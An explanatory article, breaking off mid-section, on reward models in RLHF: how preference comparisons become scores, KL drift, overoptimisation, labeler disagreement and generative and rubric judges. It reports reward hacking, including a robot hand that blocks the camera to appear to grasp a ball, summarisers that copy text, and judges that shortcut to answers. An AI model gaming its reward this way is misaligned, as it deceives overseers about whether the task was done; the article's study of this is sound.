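# Reward models: how learned scores of an agent's outputs steer its behaviour, and what happens when the score is optimised too far

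## What a reward model is and why agents are trained with one

A reward model is a learned model that scores the outputs of an AI system, called the agent. The agent may write a single reply or work through a task in many steps, and anything it could produce for a given task (a reply, an action, a whole attempt) is a candidate output. Given a task, such as a user's question, and one candidate output, the reward model returns a single number. A higher number means that people would be more likely to prefer that output. Developers use this number in place of a human judge to pick the best of several outputs or to train the agent to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Reward models became prominent mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning raw language models into assistants that follow instructions.

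### The missing reward function

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to favour actions that earn more of it. This works well when somebody can write down a rule for calculating the reward. An Atari game has a score and a board game has a winner, but answering emails and running a business have neither, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to construct it. A rough approximation is easier to write, but an agent trained on one will often satisfy the formula without doing what its designers wanted.

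Even a simulated walking robot needs a hand-built reward formula that combines terms for staying upright, moving forward and avoiding excessive control effort. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a poorly built formula can lead to reward hacking, behaviour that raises the reward without serving its purpose. Formulas for scoring text work no better. ROUGE, a long-standing measure of summary quality, counts the wording a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared it with human judgements of which of two summaries was better. ROUGE agreed with the judges about 57% of the time on summaries from an ordinary model and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from an improved one.

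People who could not write a formula for scoring summaries can still tell which of two summaries they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that qualities like tone and politeness rarely have one correct answer that an annotator could write out, and that comparing two candidates is often much easier than composing an ideal reply. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same difficulty when they asked people to score text.

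This approach assumes, as Leike and colleagues stated, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can take as much knowledge as giving it. Judging is again easier if the agent must also give an explanation that a person can follow.

But human judgement is slow, and training requires many outputs. Ziegler and colleagues trained their language models on two million episodes, each consisting of a prompt and a reply. They had 5,000 human judgements for their simplest tasks, or one for every 400 episodes, and 60,000 for summarisation, or one for every 33. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers spent thousands of hours on their training set, which came from a collection of 64,832 summary comparisons. At that pace, two million comparisons for a single training run would take about thirty times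 as long.

### Who does what

A reward model gets around this by using a sample of human judgements to learn how to score outputs. The agent produces several candidate outputs for each of a set of prompts. People compare a sample of these, two or more at a time for the same prompt, and mark which they prefer. A preference pair records one such choice as two outputs and a label for the better one. The reward model then learns to predict the labels by giving the preferred output the higher score. After that, it can score any output without a person's help, including outputs for prompts that no person ever labelled. When the agent has changed enough to produce new kinds of output, developers can send a fresh sample to the labelers and repeat the process.

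The best-known example of this arrangement is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave many pairwise comparisons, from six for four outputs to 36 for nine. The reinforcement learning stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and every reward came from the reward model. To make the reward model, the researchers took a language model with six billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which picks the next word, with one that returns a number.

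Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the reward model plays the role that the environment plays in ordinary reinforcement learning. A game computes its score by fixed rules, but developers have to learn a reward model's scoring rule from people, so the rule reflects whatever those people happened to prefer. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines a higher score as meaning that an output is more likely to be preferred by the raters who generated the data. In the InstructGPT project, the raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of the labelers and tested them on the rest, the models predicted 69.6% of the unfamiliar labelers' choices, against 72.4% for the labelers they had learned from. The score therefore carried over fairly well to new people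 from the same hiring pool. The test doesn't show whether it would carry over to a very different population, and Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to a specific group's stated preferences, not to human values at large.

### From backflips to chatbots

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years, mostly on small problems, before Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach in 2017. Their agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games, and people watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. Each clip was an excerpt from a trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions on a task. The agent acted and learned from the current reward model while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model was updated to fit the comparisons so far.

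With 700 human comparisons, the robots performed almost as well as agents with access to the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. The method matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert it never got past the first level with human feedback. The agents needed feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

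In a side experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely.

Leike and colleagues turned the technique into a research programme for alignment, the problem of getting agents to behave as their users intend. Their central idea was to have the reward model learn what to achieve and the agent learn how to achieve it. This separation lets developers examine the objective apart from the behaviour, and switch to a more capable agent without collecting the feedback again. Besides the assumption about judging, the programme rested on a second assumption, that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They did not promise that this would hold, and they left aside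 the question of whose preferences the agent should serve.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language by applying it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After training on only 5,000 comparisons to continue a story in a given style, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less smoothly, as the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, and the researchers suspected this was partly because some labelers looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned to favour copying because of this shortcut, as well as learning what labelers liked in a summary.

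Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models and worked much more closely with their labelers. The labelers' choices matched the researchers' own 77% of the time. People preferred the summaries of their model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five points.

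Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from one task to nearly everything that customers asked of a language model. Their labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which was striking evidence of the training signal's value. Three-stage training of this kind (imitation of human-written answers, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning) became a standard pipeline. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a large body of later work in which language models supply some or all of the preference labels, partly because human labeling is expensive and partly because people struggle to judge outputs on tasks where the AI surpasses them. It also lists uses outside reinforcement learning, such as filtering training data and ranking several answers before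 a user sees one.

### Policies and the two rewards

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Its policy is the probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt or situation, and training an agent means changing its policy. The reference policy is the policy before optimisation against the reward model begins. For InstructGPT, this was GPT-3 after it had learned to imitate answers written by labelers.

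The reference policy matters because the reward model was usually trained on outputs much like that policy's. As the agent moves away from the reference policy, the reward model has to score text of a kind it has seen less of, so there is less reason to trust its scores. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for penalising the agent when it drifts.

The proxy reward is the score that the agent optimises. It stands in for true quality, which nobody can observe directly in ordinary use. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a widely used way to study the gap between the two. Measuring the gap with people would have required a prohibitive number of labels, so the researchers replaced the human labellers with a large reward model of six billion parameters. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then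 trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised an agent against a proxy model and checked with the gold model, as often as they liked, whether the outputs were improving. The gold model's score, called the gold reward, is the stronger measure that represents true quality in the experiment and is never itself optimised.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with newer models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and there are up to 300,000 comparisons. This design lets researchers measure over-optimisation, which means pushing the proxy reward past the point where true quality stops improving. Its weakness is that the gold model is also a learned scorer with errors of its own, so the experiments show how a proxy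 departs from a better model but don't directly show how it departs from human judgement.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

For each possible output $y$, we take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the output's new probability. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

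Suppose that only two replies are possible and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the first reply 0.9 and the second 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats.}$$

If the first reply instead starts out rare, with a probability of 0.01 against 0.99 for the other, and training again raises it to 0.9, the same sum comes to about 3.82 nats, roughly ten times as much. Making a rare reply dominant therefore adds far more KL divergence than making a common reply somewhat more common. If the reference policy could never produce a reply, giving that reply any probability would make the divergence infinite. The order of the two policies also matters, since going from 0.9 and 0.1 back to an even split gives 0.511 nats, whereas going from the even split to 0.9 and 0.1 gives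 0.368.

Researchers estimate the KL divergence between the new policy and the original model from a sample of the new policy's replies, because they cannot sum over every possible reply. For each sampled reply, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, then average the results. Gao and colleagues observe that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little to the divergence. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly two different methods have optimised a policy.

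### A three-reply example

In this invented example, which is small enough to work out by hand, the agent has three possible replies to one prompt. The table lists how often the reference policy produces each reply, the score the reward model assigns it, and its true value, which the developers cannot see.

| Reply | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
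| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | −2 |

The reward model scores replies A and B exactly right. Reply C is rare and the worst of the three, but it gets the highest score. It might be a fluent, confident answer built around an invented fact.

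## What the score measures

In the three-reply example, reply B scored 1 and reply A scored 0. The statistical model of choices that most developers use to train a reward model gives this gap of 1 an exact meaning.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$. When a judge compares items $i$ and $j$, the chance that the judge picks $i$ is its share of their combined strength:

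$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and let the network output $r_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$, as Lambert does in his derivation, then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

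Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Reply B scores 1 higher than reply A, so the predicted chance that a person prefers B is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model that gave the bad reply C a score of 3 therefore predicted that people would choose C over A 19 times in 20. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

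Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose a labeler compares A and B and picks B. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.731, so the loss is $-\ln 0.731 \approx 0.31$. If the labeler picks A instead, the gap counts as −1, the model's probability for the choice is only 0.269, and the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss is 0.731 in the second case and 0.269 in the first, so the unexpected label moves the scores nearly three times as much as the expected one.

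With many labels for the same pair, these pushes balance out when the fitted gap matches the split in people's choices. If 73 people out of 100 choose B, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 73%, which means a gap of $\ln(73/27)$, or 0.99.

In practice there are rarely 100 labels for one pair, and the network has to generalise from pairs that one person judged once, so it risks overfitting. In the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected, each output appeared in up to eight pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also meant that the model processed each output only once.

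The formula assumes that a single number per output can represent people's preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Labelers compare replies to the same prompt, so the loss depends only on the differences between those replies' scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged.

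Suppose a reward model gives two poems written for one prompt scores of 5 and 4, and two answers to a maths question scores of 3 and 0. Another model could give the poems the same scores and the maths answers 13 and 10, and fit the labels equally well. The data therefore give no reason to call the poem that scored 5 better than the maths answer that scored 3. As Liu and colleagues put it, pairwise data identify only differences in reward. A trained network still settles on some level for each prompt, but the labels don't determine it.

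Developers can set the overall level of the scores by convention. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero. But a single shift doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. That doesn't matter when picking the best of several replies to one prompt, but comparing the average scores of two agents that answered different prompts can be badly misleading.

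The size of a gap between two scores is ambiguous too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general choice rule, Boltzmann rationality, with a parameter for how reliably people pick the option they value more. If $u$ is the quality of an output as people see it and $k$ is their consistency, the probability that they choose output $i$ over output $j$ is $\sigma(k(u_i - u_j))$. Comparisons can be used to estimate only the product of $k$ and the quality gap.

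| Consistency $k$ | Quality gap | Share choosing the better reply | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |

The last two rows produce identical data, although the better reply is twice as far ahead in one as in the other. How consistently the better reply wins also depends on the kind of flaw. If a reply with a glaring typo loses to a corrected copy 99% of the time, and a reply with a subtle, dangerous error in a drug dose loses to a correct one only 60% of the time, the typo lowers the score by 4.6 points and the dosing error lowers it by 0.4.

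If everyone picks the same reply from a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap is best. For this reason, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) added a small penalty on large scores to their analysis in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The gap for a unanimous pair then depends on the size of the penalty or on when training stops.

### Correctness, confidence, welfare and forecasts

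A Bradley–Terry model learns from comparisons between answers, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is correct. If two answers to a maths question are both wrong, one is still preferred and gets the higher score. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which do estimate correctness. They learn from answers marked right or wrong and return a probability that an answer is right.

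Even when a person prefers the correct answer, the label doesn't record why. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct, but someone who only liked its careful tone would have left the same label. InstructGPT, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility, and the reward model learned to reward it too.

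The score doesn't measure a judge's confidence. Two replies may score the same because everyone finds them equally good, because people firmly disagree, or because nobody can tell and everyone guesses, since all three cases give an even split. Stiennon and colleagues asked their labelers how confident they were in each choice and tried filtering the data by their answers. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but dropping them still made the reward model worse. The score also comes with no margin of error, so an output unlike anything in the training data gets a number that looks as definite as any other.

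The score also does not measure how much an output benefits the person who receives it. The InstructGPT labelers were judging replies to customers' prompts, and had to guess from the text what the customers wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that labelers usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a reply follows the instructions. They call this a judgement of "goodness-of-a-kind". A reply can be good of its kind without being good for the user overall, as when a student who needs to learn how to write an essay is given a flawless one.

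Finally, a reward model can be confused with a value function, a second learned model in many reinforcement learning systems. A value function predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given point onwards if it keeps behaving as it does now. Suppose an agent has written half a reply, and from here it finishes well half the time, for a score of 4, and badly the other half, for a score of 0. The value of the half-written reply is 2. If training improves the agent so that it always finishes well, the value rises to 4, although the reward model and the text so far are the same. Ouyang and colleagues started their value function as a copy of the reward model, but the two did different jobs from then on.

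### When people want different things

Labelers have different tastes, though the discussion so far has treated them as one judge with some noise. The reward model's input normally doesn't identify who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from that input. Their example is a college admissions chatbot that learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

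Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users are in this group, and that each of them loses 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 10. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units. But four users out of five prefer the reply that leaves it out, so that reply scores higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

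Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of options compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. In another invented example, 55% of people like short replies, 45% like long ones, and everyone would be nearly as happy with a medium one.

| Reply | Worth to the 55% | Worth to the 45% | Average worth | Comparisons won |
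|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 55% |
| Medium | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 50% |
| Long | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 45% |

The medium reply is by far the best compromise, but the short one gets the highest score. An agent trained on this score would learn to give short replies, which are worthless to nearly half its users.

Another of their theorems shows that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are, because comparisons show which option each person prefers but not by how much. Ordinary noise is less of a problem. If people's judgements scatter around a shared view in the same way for every option, the scores still rank the options correctly.

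Average benefit may not always be the better standard. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of a small group with extreme and dangerous wishes. A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, a labeler who wants one style to win has a reason to rank its closest rival last.

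The researchers also looked for hidden context in real data. They used an Anthropic dataset in which labelers chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, by checking how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy. A model trained on all the labels was decent at judging helpfulness, with 68.2% accuracy, but it preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases. The two groups of labelers had used different criteria, and this conflict was hidden when their labels were combined into a single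 score.

One remedy is to have the reward model return a range of possible scores for each output. In one version of this method, the output explained 53% of the variation in scores on the pooled data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone. The drop shows that something is missing from the input, even if nobody recorded what it was. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%.

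### Labelers who are fooled, and labelers who disagree

Labelers can also agree and be wrong. In 2017 OpenAI described training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgements of video clips. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Collecting more labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced the reward model's error.

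If the people who label the training data judge outputs by the wrong things, having them evaluate the trained agent doesn't reveal the error. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate their language models with workers from the company that had supplied the training labels. A good result would show that the models had learned to satisfy those workers, but not that the workers were judging what mattered. The researchers published samples of the models' text so that readers could judge for themselves.

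Disagreement among labelers makes a reward model's accuracy hard to interpret. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with one another (72.6%). These averages don't show how much better the models could have done, because that depends on how the disagreement was spread across the pairs of outputs. If the labelers were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree about 72.6% of the time, and even a perfect predictor would be right no more often than that. They would also agree about 72.6% of the time if they split 84 to 16 on every pair, but a model that always picked the majority's choice would then be right 84% of the time.

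A separate group of InstructGPT labelers, who had taken no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did. Higher agreement doesn't make them better judges, because labelers can share the same mistake. In an earlier experiment, human evaluators rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object because it was between the object and the camera.

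Some disagreement comes from carelessness or chance, and extra labels can average it out. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three labelers matched it 77% of the time. Removing the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model.

### What the reward model brings with it

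The score depends on the model's original training as well as on people's labels. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and the labelled comparisons used to train it further cover only a tiny part of what it may later have to score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting model still influences the scores after this further training.

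Researchers took ten leading reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and gave them 54 variations on questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer, rather than sampling a few. They then checked how two groups of words from a psychologists' word list ranked. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

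The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten answers a Gemma-based model scored highest included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model. Each ranking is within a single prompt, so the arbitrary constant in the scores can't explain these differences.

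The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, even before those models had learned to follow instructions. But the ten reward models also differed in their training data and methods, so the researchers isolated the effect of the starting model by training their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with the same data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then remained steady. On a second dataset, they trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons and found that it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference, which is more than Stiennon and colleagues collected in total.

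Training on 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap between reward models built on Llama or Gemma and those built on Qwen, a third family of language models. A large gap also remained between a Llama reward model and a Gemma one that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their method was designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

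One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" may matter little when the agent is fixing a spreadsheet. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers a few words long. The result is still good evidence that two developers can train reward models on the same labels and get models with different values, at least where the labels have little bearing on the question.

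### Are preferences the right target?

A more basic objection is that even a perfect record of people's preferences would be the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a view "preferentist" if it holds that preferences represent human values well and that an aligned AI system should satisfy them. This view is often implicit. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 alignment papers, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

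Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference is the end product of reasoning about values such as honesty or beauty, and that it omits the reasons, which makes it hard to predict what a person would want in a new situation. Preferences also change over time, sometimes because people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and it is unclear which preferences an AI system should then serve. Some choices leave people with no preference at all, such as the choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. A single score can't represent this, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

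They propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to each system's role, such as what makes a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. Reward models can still fit this proposal. In their view, labelers who judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless are already applying such standards, and a machine can learn an approximation of the standards from the labelers' choices. They also accept that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks like planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration off against another. Their objection applies fully when developers treat the score as a measure of what is good for a person across all of life.

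*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that preference data will probably remain important because they are abundant, and because the alternatives tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic. It adds that standards for a role don't get rid of hard choices, since the standards can conflict. The jailbreak experiment supports the point about conflict. Helpfulness and harmlessness are both standards for a good assistant, and the trouble began when one score had to cover both. The point about democracy is weaker against a proposal that calls for broad negotiation, although nobody has shown that such a negotiation would work at scale.

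However, the reply accepts much of the criticism. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily between options they couldn't rank, or may have talked themselves into a preference while deciding. The recorded choice is the same in each case.

Researchers could instead ask people directly about the values behind their choices. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to state their value priorities alongside their answers to specific questions. People with different priorities sometimes gave similar answers, so the answers alone would not have revealed those priorities. General questionnaires about values were also a weak guide to what people prioritised in a specific situation, which suggests that asking people for their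 values once, in the abstract, is not a good substitute for judgements about particular cases.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models the choice of when to settle the trade-offs as an economic problem. Training on a fixed set of preferences helps if the goal is stable and the reward matches true quality, but it reduces flexibility if users want different things or their goals are likely to change. Leaving the trade-offs until later requires users to make them well, which some will find too demanding.

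*AI Agents and Hard Choices* sketches a way to keep the trade-offs visible. An agent would have several reward models, each weighting the relevant goals a little differently but within the range people consider acceptable. If all of them ranked the same option highest, the agent would choose it. Otherwise, it would treat the choice as a hard one. The idea is philosophical so far, and the paper doesn't test it in a real system.

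## Kinds of reward model and what they score

A basic reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Some newer reward models write an assessment before giving a score, or mark the reply against a list of criteria. Others score individual steps of the agent's work, either alongside the finished result or instead of it. These choices affect the resources needed to produce a score and how the score tends to go wrong.

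### A score straight from the network

The cheapest design is the one Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. The layer that returns the number is called a scalar head. The network reads the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$ together and condenses them into a long list of numbers, $h(x,y)$. The scalar head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

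If the list were 0.5, −1 and 2, the weights were 2, 1 and 0.5, and $b = 0$, the score would be $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. Training on preference pairs adjusts the weights and usually the rest of the network too.

Scoring a reply takes one pass through the network and generates no text, so developers can score every output even in a long training run. But the score is only a number, such as 3.2, and nobody can tell from it whether the reply was scored for its accuracy or its length.

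Scalar models also tend to do poorly on unfamiliar material. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that most reward models, and scalar ones especially, can lose a lot of accuracy when the subject, difficulty or even format of the reasoning changes. For example, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a popular test of whether a reward model picks the better reply, but only 56.6% on each of two other tests, one based on human preferences and the other on correctness.

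### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model writes its assessment as text, and a short program extracts the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues built one, DeepSeek-GRM, from a Gemma language model with 27 billion parameters. Given a prompt and one or more replies, it first writes the principles that matter for that prompt, such as factual accuracy for a history question. It then critiques the replies against those principles and gives each reply a whole-number score from 1 to 10. When the researchers removed the principle-writing step, average accuracy over four tests fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

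The training data were ordinary preference data, with one reply to each prompt known to be the best. The researchers first had existing models write many judgements, removed the wrong ones and the prompts that were too easy, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the best reply got the highest score and −1 otherwise. This reward depends only on the final scores, so a critique with bad reasoning still earns +1 if it ends in the right ranking. The researchers saw something similar when they put the right answer in the prompt to help the model produce training examples, as some critiques took a shortcut to that answer, especially on reasoning tasks.

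A scalar model gives the same reply the same score every time, but a generative model can write a different critique each time. Developers can therefore take several judgements from a generative model and add up the scores. Suppose four judgements, each on a scale of 1 to 10, give reply A scores of 7, 6, 8 and 7, and reply B scores of 7, 7, 6 and 6. The first judgement is a tie, but A wins by 28 to 26 overall. Adding the scores also makes the scale finer, since totals can range from 4 to 40.

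| How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a verdict | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One judgement, always choosing the likeliest next word | 69.9% |
| One judgement, sampled with some randomness | 67.9% |
| Sum of 8 sampled judgements | 70.6% |
| Sum of 32 sampled judgements | 71.0% |
| Sum of the best 16 of 32, chosen by a second model | 72.8% |

Voting over 32 sampled judgements scored 1.1 points higher than taking the single most likely judgement. The gain over one randomly sampled judgement was 3.1 points, because a random sample scored 2 points lower than the most likely judgement. Using the second model to filter out bad judgements added another 1.8 points. That model was itself a scalar reward model, trained to predict whether a judgement was correct.

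The main drawback of generative judges is the amount of computing they need, because the model must generate every word of every critique. Running eight judgements in parallel takes little extra time but about eight times as much computing as running one. Liu, Wang and colleagues accept that this limits large-scale use during training.

It isn't clear that the extra computation always improves the score. The same researchers trained a scalar model from the same Gemma model on compatible data, and it averaged 68.6% overall, 1.3 points below DeepSeek-GRM's likeliest judgement. On the correctness test, the scalar model scored 66.7% and DeepSeek-GRM 59.8%, rising only to 63.2% with 32 votes and the filter. The researchers suspect that a scalar model picks up hidden signs of a correct solution, whereas a generative one has to follow the reasoning well enough to examine it. On RMB, a broader test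 of helpfulness and harmlessness, however, the scalar model scored 57.9% and DeepSeek-GRM 69.0%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues are more positive about generative judges, which they say generally perform better. They also found that a language model's skill as a judge closely tracks its skill at solving reasoning problems. This suggests that errors are likely on problems too hard for the judge to solve, even though it can still write a fluent critique and give a definite score.

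### Rubrics with weights

A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a rubric judge is a language model that decides whether a reply meets each one. A program then combines the answers into a score. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, a simple way to combine them is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In this invented example, a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether they are owed a refund for a cancelled flight. Reply X is correct but curt, while reply Y is friendly and complete but gets the main point wrong.

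| Criterion | Weight | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether the airline owes a refund | 5 | Yes | No |
| Gives the deadline for claims | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Links to the claim form | 1 | No | Yes |
| Is polite | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.8** | **0.5** |

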